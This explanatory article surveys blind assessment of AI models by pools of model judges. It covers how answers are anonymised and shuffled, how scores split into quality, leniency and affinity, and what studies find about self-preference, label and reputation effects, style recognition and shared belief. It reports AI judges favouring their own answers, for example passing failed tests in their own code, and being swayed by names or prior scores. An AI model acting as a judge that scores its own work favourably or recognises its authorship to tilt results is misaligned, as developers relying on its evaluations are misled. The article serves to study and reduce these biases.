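# Blind assessment of AI models by pools of model judges of mixed capability

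## What it means for models to judge each other's work blind

In a blind assessment by a pool of model judges, several language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same questions. Several models, often the same ones, then score the answers without seeing which model wrote them. A model that scores answers is a *judge*, and the model that wrote an answer is its *author model*. The *pool* is the set of judges in one assessment, which many papers call a "panel" or "jury".

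Developers use model judges mainly because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can't look up which of two travel posts about Hawaii is better, for example. Human raters can decide, but they are slow and cost money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could replace them. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare answers to 80 two-part questions, and they collected verdicts on the same material from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. A model judge also writes out its reasons, which a developer can read and dispute. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues called model judging the de facto standard for open-ended evaluation.

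In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (5 models make 10 pairs per question, 12 make 66), but that single grades can miss small differences and shift more when the judge changes. A judge can also rank a whole list. In *LLM-Crowdsourced*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models take turns setting a mathematics problem, had the others answer it, and converted each judge's ranking of its rivals into scores.

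In any of these formats, the developer can add a reference answer to the prompt, which helps a good deal on questions with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and showed it that solution before grading, the failures fell to 3.

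### What blinding and a mixed pool are each for

*Blind judging* withholds the author model's name and other explicit signs of identity, so that a judge assesses the answer rather than the name. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues ran, already did this with human voters, who saw two anonymous answers and learned the models' names only after voting. Even labels that carry no information sway model judges. An early version of Claude tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". A judge may still recognise its own style under blinding, a limit that Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) acknowledge for their own protocol in *Agents-as-Peers*.

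Hiding names also doesn't remove a judge's own scoring habits. Some judges score higher than others, and in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) judges agreed little even on identical answers. With a pool, the verdict depends on several judges rather than one.

A *mixed-capability pool* is a pool whose judges differ markedly in how well they do the tasks they are judging. Some pools are mixed because they include smaller models, which are cheap and come from many developers. Others are mixed because the models being assessed judge one another, and those models are rarely equally good. The simplest alternative is to let the strongest model judge alone, but then its judgments alone determine the ratings of its own work and its rivals' work. The drawback of a mixed pool is that a weak judge may miss an error that a strong one would catch.

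Hiding the models' names and pooling several judges cannot replace each other. Ten judges who all see a famous name may all give that model the benefit of the doubt, and a single judge who sees no names can still be harsh.

### A short history

Zheng and colleagues named most of the faults that later work tries to correct. *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. They showed judges pairs of near-identical answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers. They padded 23 answers by restating every item of a list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

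*Self-enhancement bias*, a judge's preference for its own answers, was harder to establish. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the bias existed, because they had little data and saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

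Those judges are long out of date, but the biases have persisted. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports all three in judges that read images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction that suits one developer's models may not suit another's.

Li, Patel and Du (2023) introduced peer ranking in *PRD* within weeks of the first study, borrowing from research on students who grade each other's work. Each model was both contestant and reviewer, with names hidden. All reviewers started with equal weight. After each round, the method reset each reviewer's weight according to its win rate as a contestant. This continued until the weights stopped changing, when the weakest reviewer had almost no influence. The weighted pool matched the human majority in 67.3% of comparisons, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. This modest gain rests on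 the assumption that models which answer well also judge well.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced a single large judge with three smaller models from different developers (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). Each model scored answers independently. The researchers then combined the scores by vote for questions with a right answer and by average for the rest. This jury agreed with human judgments more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

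Later work has mostly combined the two ideas. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put 15 models of very unequal ability into one anonymous review, learned a weight for each, and gradually removed the lowest-scoring reviewers until 60% were gone. Margalit and colleagues had 12 models write the questions, answer them and judge the answers. They also ran the judging three times, varying whether names were visible and whether the order of answers was fixed, to measure how each affected the scores.

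### Impartial is not the same as accurate

An assessment is *impartial* when answers of equal quality get the same result, regardless of which model wrote them or which judges scored them. It is accurate when its result matches the quality of the answers. An assessment can have either property without the other.

A pool of judges can be impartial and still be wrong. If every judge believes the same popular misconception, the pool will mark down any author who corrects it and reward any author who repeats it, regardless of who they are, and swapping one judge for another will not change the result. Another pool might get the average score over all answers exactly right but still favor one author over another, giving one half a point too much and the other half a point too little.

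Testing the judges' accuracy requires a *reference label*, a verdict from outside the pool such as a known correct answer or an expert's rating. Agreement among the judges can't replace it because, as Margalit and colleagues warn, judges may share training data and mistakes.

Theorists of peer selection use "impartial" more narrowly, to describe a procedure in which no participant's report directly affects its own chance of selection. Leaving out self-ratings does not meet that standard, because a model can still raise its own rank by giving its rivals low scores.

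### Taking a score apart

Psychologists had an equation for this situation before there were model judges. When every member of a group rates every other, the *social relations model*, as Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020) present it in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, splits each rating into an overall mean and three effects. If the ratings are of liking, the effects are how much the rater likes people in general, how much people in general like the person rated, and how much this rater likes this person in particular. The version for model judges folds the mean into the author's quality and writes out the noise:

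**score = author's quality + judge's leniency + affinity + noise**

*Leniency* is how high a judge scores on average compared with other judges of the same answers, and *severity* is the opposite. *Affinity* is the part of a score that is specific to one pairing of judge and author and isn't explained by the author's quality or the judge's severity. It includes *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants, and *family preference*, the same tendency toward models from the judge's own developer or model line. *Noise* is whatever would change if the same judge scored the same answer again.

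In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fit a closely related equation to real scores. They use human ratings as the measure of quality, include separate terms for self-preference and family preference, and add a multiplier for how closely each judge follows the human scores.

Leniency in this equation is only relative, because raising every author's quality by one point and lowering every judge's leniency by one point would leave all the scores unchanged. The usual convention is to make the leniencies average zero. Zhu and colleagues adopt this convention and explain that any bias shared by all the judges then becomes part of the quality term.

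In a small example without noise, models A, B and C have quality 8, 7 and 6. As judges, their leniency is 0, −1 and +1, and each adds one point when scoring its own answer. Every judge scores every author, which makes this a *fully crossed design*.

| Judge | Answer by A | Answer by B | Answer by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leniency 0) | 8 + 0 + 1 = **9** | 7 + 0 = **7** | 6 + 0 = **6** |
| B (leniency −1) | 8 − 1 = **7** | 7 − 1 + 1 = **7** | 6 − 1 = **5** |
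| C (leniency +1) | 8 + 1 = **9** | 7 + 1 = **8** | 6 + 1 + 1 = **8** |
| Average | 8.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 |

With judge A alone, the order is right but A's lead over B is two points when it should be one. Judge B puts A and B level, and judge C puts B and C level. Averaging the scores from all three judges restores the true order and gaps. The same three judges score every model, so their leniency affects all the averages equally, and the extra point each model gives itself raises its own average by a third of a point. This works only if every judge favours itself equally, and real judges do not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant average self-preference across ten judges, but large differences between them.

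Discarding the self-scores makes the results worse in this example. The averages become 8 for A, 7.5 for B and 5.5 for C. Their mean is 7, the same as the mean of the true qualities, so the pool is right on average, but it is unfair to particular authors because B's score is half a point too high and C's is half a point too low. This happens because B, a severe judge, and C, a lenient one, no longer score their own work.

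The table also shows why a high self-score proves little. Comparing the score each judge gives itself with the scores it gives the others puts favouritism at 2.5 points for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. Comparing each self-score with what the other judges gave the same answer puts it at 1 for A, −0.5 for B and 2.5 for C. The true figure is 1 for all three. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object to the first method because it counts good answers as favouritism, and to the second because it doesn't account for how strict each judge is. In this table, subtracting both the judge's average and the author's average from each score gives the true figure, with every self-score exactly one point above the rest.

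Whether blinding removes the extra point depends on why the judge adds it. If the judge adds it on seeing its own name, hiding the names removes it, and all three judges then rank the models correctly. But judge B would still give A's answer a 7, and judge C would also give C's much weaker answer a 7, so an assessment that sent each answer to only one judge could rate the two answers equal. If the judge adds the point because it favors a familiar style, hiding the names may not remove it.

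An error shared by all the judges is harder to detect. If all three add two points to C's answers because they are long, C's scores rise to 8, 7 and 10. The scores would be the same if C's quality were 8 and the judges ignored length, so the table alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and score the answers on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash gave the five models' answers an average of 8.99, while GPT-5.2 gave them 7.55. That difference is far larger than the half point or less that often separates competing models on leaderboards. Depending on the judge, one of three models came first. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five, tied for first by its own scores but came last by consensus.

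That result looks like self-preference, and may partly be, but Qwen's five scores all lie between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the same authors range from 5.99 to 8.68. Qwen has low *discrimination*, which is how strongly a judge's scores separate better answers from worse ones, and a single number for leniency doesn't capture this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the same problem with essays that humans had marked out of 1,000. Individual judges ranged from 30 points above the human marks on average to 189 below. As a group, the judges gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact of sorting essays by an imperfect human mark, so the true figures are probably smaller, but on some sets of essays no constant adjustment would correct the scores.

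## How to hide who wrote each answer

The developer blinds the answers after collecting them and before sending them to the judges. A short program removes whatever points to each answer's author and gives the answer a neutral label such as "Response 3". It also keeps a private key that links the labels to the models, so that the developer can credit each score to the right model afterwards. The judge should receive only the question, the answers and the scoring instructions.

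### Names and metadata

Researchers need to remove the model's name, its developer's name, and the other details attached to each answer. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare models that plan short surveys for study participants. The study hid the model names, how each model had learned its task, and the identifiers of the cases and participants.

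A filename alone can change a score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to rate the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the filename, which appeared as a line in the prompt, from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and so on. Each judge rated each version 152 times. When the filename contained a chatbot's name, rather than "Sergey" or no name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the documents 0.09 points lower on average, Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 higher.

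Those averages are small, but the effects on single documents can be larger. Sonnet scored an extract from a book 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under a rival's, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. A developer can't leave the names in and subtract a fixed correction, because it would have the wrong sign for some documents. The effect may also depend on how the text reaches the judge. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's score when the text came through one service, made no difference when it came through another Claude model, and lowered the score when Popov uploaded the text as a file.

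If people wrote some of the answers, the program should hide that too. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that model judges, like human readers, trust a text more when it is labelled as human-written than when the same text is labelled as AI-generated.

Telling judges to ignore names is less reliable than removing the names. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told judges to disregard the assistants' names when comparing pairs of answers. They then replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, putting a strong model's name on the worse answer and a weak model's name on the better one. They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Several of these favored the answer with the strong model's name despite the instruction. The ordinary language models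 from 2026 were less biased across the tests as a whole.

### Sentences in which a model names itself

A model may also reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its developer when it declines a request or explains what it can't do. The program can search every answer for the names of all the models and developers in the assessment and replace them with "an AI assistant". Replacing the name is safer than deleting the whole sentence, which may contain something the judge should reward, such as an honest statement of the model's limits.

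A simple search for names goes wrong when the question is about AI companies, because the names are part of the answer. Someone has to read those answers and change only the self-references, or drop the question.

The developer can prevent some of this when collecting the answers. Margalit and colleagues asked their models to reply in at most 200 words, which limits differences in length, and to avoid openings such as "Based on...", which removes one recognisable habit. They also told the judges not to count citations or phrases like "I searched" for or against an answer, and not to try to identify the author. Such instructions are simple to add, but a developer can't easily check whether a judge followed them.

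### Whether to equalise formatting

Some models use headings and tables, and others write in plain paragraphs. Whether to remove these differences depends on what the assessment is meant to measure. If people will read the answers as the models wrote them, layout is part of their quality, and a judge should see it. If only correctness matters, layout mostly helps the judge guess which model wrote the answer.

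*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) took a light approach. Before three model judges compared the answers, the same code converted all of them to markdown, a simple text format for headings and lists. This removes differences in file format, but if a model tends to write long lists, its answers will still contain them.

A stronger approach is to have another model rewrite every answer in one style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues did this with 90 research proposals, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewriting can introduce mistakes or lose detail, and the judges end up scoring the rewriter's work as well as the author's. The rewriter's style might also suit some judges better than others. Haiku was not one of the ten judges in that experiment, but another Claude model, Opus 4.7, was. A developer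 who is unsure about rewriting can have the judges score the original and rewritten versions of a sample of answers and see whether the ranking changes.

### A new order for each judge and question

If the program hides every name but always lists the answers in the same order, with model X first, the label "Response 1" identifies X. A judge that favors the first answer it reads will then favor X on every question, and adding more questions does not remove this bias.

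Keeping the better answer in a fixed position can also hide a fault in the judge. CALM, an earlier set of bias tests, always showed the better answer first, so a judge that simply preferred first answers would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues, who built on CALM, changed the order so that the better answer came first in only half of the pairs.

The order of the answers should differ between judges as well as between questions. If all the judges read the answers to a question in the same order, they may all favour the same answer because of its position, and averaging their scores won't remove that advantage. With a separate shuffle for each judge, the advantage falls on different answers and partly cancels out. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, shuffled this way when eight models judged one another's medical answers. They used a fixed seed,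 a starting number that lets anyone reproduce the orders.

With few questions, a random shuffle may by chance put one model first too often. The survey-planning study avoided this by balancing the positions, so that each side came first in 38 or 37 of its 75 cases. It then repeated every comparison in reverse order, which doubles the number of judgments but also helps to check the judge's reliability. Position matters less than it used to when there are only two answers. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Shuffling is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and a long list may be harder to judge evenly than a pair.

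### A fresh session

Each request to a judge should start a new session, so that the judge reads nothing from earlier work. This matters most when the judges also wrote the answers. If a model judges in the same conversation in which it wrote its answer, it can see that answer in its earlier turn, so hiding the name achieves nothing.

Showing judges a previous score can also bias them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

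Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried warning the judge to disregard this information. When GPT-4.1 judged a single text, the score fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. When GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into categories, a wrong earlier label in the prompt lowered accuracy by almost 8 percentage points without the warning and by an estimated zero with it. These results cover only two tasks and older judges, but they suggest that a warning helps in some settings and not in others. Leaving the score out of the prompt prevents it from influencing the judge.

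Sample answers in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge of financial advice whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after the researchers added one example of a four-point answer. A developer who uses examples should therefore give a judge the same ones for every author.

A judge that ranks answers has to see them together, so a fresh session usually contains one question and all its answers.

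### What names and fixed order did in one pool

Margalit and colleagues, who first posted their work under the title *PeerRank*, measured the effects of names and order in a full pool. Their 12 models wrote 35 questions each, or 420 in all, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Without the self-scores, each answer had 11 scores, or 55,440 scores in total. The researchers collected that many in each of three conditions:

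| Condition | Model names | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with names | Visible | Random |
| Blind, in fixed order | Hidden | Fixed |
| Shuffled and blind | Hidden | Random |

The shuffled and blind condition produced the official ranking and served as the baseline. Comparing it with the first condition shows the effect of visible names, and comparing it with the second shows the effect of the fixed order. No condition combined visible names with a fixed order, so the experiment can't show whether the two effects add up or interact.

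Showing model names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Keeping the answers in a fixed order had a clearer effect. The model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than in the baseline, while the largest drop for any later slot was 0.16 points. A 0.39-point advantage is enough to change the ranking of models with close averages.

The experiment doesn't establish that coming first is worth 0.39 points. The judges scored the same answers both times, so answer quality doesn't affect the comparison. But only one model ever occupied the first slot, and the same rival always came straight after it. That model's answers may also gain more from coming first than another model's would. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have had to rotate every model through every slot, so Margalit and colleagues describe the figure as one model's sensitivity to how the answers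 were presented. Shuffling deals with the problem whatever its cause, because each model then comes first on about 35 of the 420 questions for each judge.

### Reputation and self-favouring

A visible name can affect a score in two ways. The judge may be biased for or against the named model, perhaps because its training text contained many opinions about chatbots. The judge may also favour an answer because the name on it is its own.

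In a pool of ten judges, self-favouring affects only one of a model's ten scores, but a famous name can raise all ten. Leaving out self-scores doesn't remove this reputation bias. Like any bias that all the judges share, it can't be detected from the scores alone.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested the effect of labelling answers with real model names, both correct and incorrect. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then judged the posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of swapped names.

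Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time without names, 11% with the true names, and 51% when the same posts carried Claude's name, so it was evidently not favouring its own name. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with the true names, and 18% when they carried Gemini's name. Claude may have been favouring itself, but the other judges also preferred posts with Claude's name, so reputation would explain the result equally well.

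These swings probably overstate the effect of a single name. Swapping the names also changed the rivals' labels, and a vote for the best post can flip on a small difference. When the judges instead rated the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the names moved the ratings by at most 12 points out of 100. The experiment also used only 30 posts. Popov tested newer judges and found much smaller average effects and no consistent preference for a judge's own name. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the names hardly changed how much judges favoured their own medical answers. The effect of names seems to depend on the judges, the names and the task.

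### Labels without a reputation

Chae and colleagues separated the two effects by using labels that named no model. They also wanted to remove writing style, which might let a judge recognise its own work, so they had models select text instead of writing it. Each of ten models chose 20 items from a shared list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

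In the first experiment, the ten models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without any labels. Seven of them scored their own selections higher on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, and estimated how much a judge added to the scores of its own work.

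The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but fell to 0.003 points, effectively zero, without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. For every quality, at least 81% of these two judges' scores were on two neighbouring values. Scores that vary so little can look like favouritism, as they may have with Qwen 2.5 7B.

That doesn't prove that blind judges never favour themselves. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the average was still 0.18, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.44. That range is compatible with both no self-preference and a fair amount of it. The result also comes from lists rather than prose, so we can learn little from it about judges that can recognise a style.

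In the second experiment, the researchers added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs in which it had given nearly the same blind score to one of its own selections and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection three times labelled as "your own selection" and three times labelled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

The "your own" label raised scores on all four qualities by 0.29 to 0.57 points. The true source of the selection had almost no effect. Under the "your own" label, the judges gave an average of 4.92 to their own selections and 4.91 to other models'. Under the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. No model's name appeared, so reputation can't explain the gap between the labels.

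The experiment with research proposals gave a similar but less uniform result. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Labels like these can also lead a model to favour another's answer over its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debates in which copies of one model read each other's answers and then revised their own. When two copies disagreed and labels showed which answer was whose, one version of Qwen switched to the other copy's answer far more often than it kept its own. The gap between the two rates was 0.61 on a general-knowledge test, and it shrank to 0.02 without the labels. Most of the models tested deferred to others rather than favouring themselves. Debate is a different task from scoring, but labels changed the outcome in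 both.

A developer's instructions to a blind pool should say nothing about where the answers came from. Even telling the judges that the answers come from "another language model", which names nobody, would make some judges harsher than others. Compared with blind scoring, that label lowered the scores given by Qwen3.6-35B by 0.52 points and those given by GPT-5.5 by 0.34, while those given by Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed.

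## What judges can still recognise when names are removed

Even without names, the text of an answer can lead a judge to favour its own work in three ways. The judge may recognise its own style. It may give higher scores to text that it finds easy to predict, which its own text usually is. It may also agree with what the answer says, because a model that gets a question wrong will often make the same mistake when it checks the answer. A developer can edit an answer's style, but editing its content would change what the judge has to assess.

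### Recognising one's own style

Early studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this on summaries of news articles. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models could to some extent distinguish their own text from text by people or other models, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own text. The same year, Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models picked whichever answer they thought best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text did little better than guessing.

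St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of this disagreement to how the studies asked the question. They tested 21 models on answers to 250 prompts, from summarising to coding. In one version, the judge saw two answers, one its own, and had to say which it had written. Judges were nearly always right when the other author was much weaker, and did worse than chance when it was much stronger. This is what we would expect if judges tend to claim the better answer.

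This habit doesn't explain everything. St. Amand and colleagues also estimated how often a judge would be right against a model with the same rating on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The average was 60% when the judge saw both answers and 54% when it saw one at a time. Guessing would give 50%. Judges varied a lot, with estimates of 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B and 53% for GPT-4.1 when they saw both answers.

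They then trained three smaller models to recognise their own text and had them rank answers to everyday requests. After one form of this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before. When they trained it to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B's rankings mostly shifted in the opposite direction. The GPT-OSS results suggest that recognition can cause favouritism, although the training may just have taught the model to pick text in a certain style, whatever the question.

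### Changing two words, or all of them

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce judges' favouritism towards their own answers by making those answers harder to recognise. They used multiple-choice questions with known correct answers, based on passages of roughly 4,200 words. Five models each chose an option and explained the choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

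They focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, and called it harmful self-preference when the judge still chose its own. In a separate prompt, they asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Across these cases, claiming to have written the wrong answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

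That correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that rates its own wrong answer as correct may prefer it for that reason, and may also label it as its own because it looks like the better answer. Editing the answers is a better test because it changes how recognisable they are without changing their content.

Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges were then less likely to identify their own answers and to choose their own wrong ones. Among four further judges, Mistral Small picked the rival's correct answer 34% of the time after the change, up from 27%, and Kimi K2 did so 32% of the time, up from 29%. Both still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three.

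The edits might have worked by making the answers worse, so Mahbub and Feng checked for that. The same edits changed a judge's verdicts much less when the answers came from two other models. People who compared 500 answers before and after editing saw no difference in quality.

In the next test, each judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers would read like the judge's own work. The judges then identified their own answers more often than before, and favoured their own wrong answers more. Harmful self-preference should have fallen further if style were its only cause.

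### Why agreement survives blinding

Once both answers have the same style, they differ mainly in what they claim. Suppose a question asks why a character left home. The judge misreads the passage and answers "out of fear", while another model correctly answers "out of duty". When the judge compares the two answers, it may misread the passage again and choose "fear", however the answers are worded. Mahbub and Feng call this *shared belief*. A reader commenting on a forum post, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, offers the same intuition that a model checks an answer by, in effect, answering the question again, and that two runs of one model are more likely to agree than two different models.

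Style still matters to some judges. In another test, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that each judge saw its rival's option explained in the judge's own writing and its own option explained in the rival's. The three larger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option, but the two smaller ones did not, and their accuracy fell.

Shared belief also makes it hard to tell how much a judge favours an answer because it is its own, since any other model that misread the passage in the same way would benefit just as much. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran the reading-comprehension experiment with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how likely the judge was to choose it.

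| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Difference from choosing another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

The two small judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Llama-4-Scout did favour its own, but by 6.5 points, far less than the 35.3% suggests. Most of the apparent favouritism arose because judges had trouble with questions they had already got wrong. Even the 6.5 points may not be purely an effect of style, because the control ensured that the answers compared were all wrong, but not that they chose the same wrong option.

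Complete blinding would have to hide the answer's claims, which the judge needs to read. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference would require separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. Blinding can still remove clues to the author that are unrelated to quality. To catch mistakes that the judge and the author share, a developer needs something else, such as a reference answer in the prompt or other judges that make different mistakes.

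### Familiar text and yes-or-no questions

Familiarity has an exact measure. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the token's *log-probability*. *Perplexity* turns the average log-probability into a measure of how surprising a whole text is to the model:

**perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)**

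For example, if a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Low perplexity means the text is easy for that model to predict.

In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them, meaning low in perplexity. If that were the full explanation, self-preference should vanish among answers of similar perplexity. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), as part of a larger study of *rubrics*, which are lists of separate yes-or-no criteria for an answer. A rubric might reduce favouritism because a question like "Does the answer avoid commas?" leaves a judge little room for taste.

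Pombal and colleagues gave 12 judges two sets of criteria that a program could check: instructions about the form of an answer, and tests that code should pass. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Most judges had a ratio above 1 on the coding tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the failed tests in its own code, but only 1.9% of those in code by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. Part of that gap exists because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's code with Claude Sonnet 4.5's on tests that both failed, the ratio was 5.5. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

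Rubrics showed much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, and about as much as direct scoring. Switching to a rubric could therefore help a developer who compares answers in pairs, but one who already uses scores would probably gain little. Some self-preference also remains when the criteria call for more judgment. On a set of medical conversations, where the majority verdict of five models served as the reference, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more.

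To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers by their perplexity for each of nine judges. For the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for instructions, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the bias on code. The test provides little evidence about less predictable answers, because few of them were the judges' own.

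Recognition made a larger difference. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges identified as their own and 0.72 for their other answers. As with Mahbub and Feng's correlation, part of this difference may come from judges claiming whatever they think is good.

### How to test a blind

Before relying on the scores, a developer can test whether the judges can tell which model wrote each answer. The simplest test is to ask them, in a new session so that the question can't affect the scoring. St. Amand and colleagues told each judge that one of two answers was its own, asked which, and then asked again with the answers in the opposite order. A judge that guesses would be right 50% of the time on average. On 400 separate pairs, it would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a score of 60% would be good evidence that a judge can sometimes recognise its own answers. If the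 judge must instead pick the author from 12 models that wrote equally many answers, guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

If a judge sees one answer at a time and most were written by other models, it can score well at recognising its own answers by always replying "not mine". St. Amand and colleagues prevented this by giving equal weight to the judge's accuracy on its own answers and on other answers. A low score does not show that the blind is secure. A judge that always claims the better answer as its own may do worse than chance against a strong rival, so the developer should look separately at pairs of similar quality.

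A judge doesn't have to recognise itself for a blind to fail. Knowing the developer is enough for family preference or for a bias based on reputation. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers. They showed five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates:

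| Model asked | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right developer, texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

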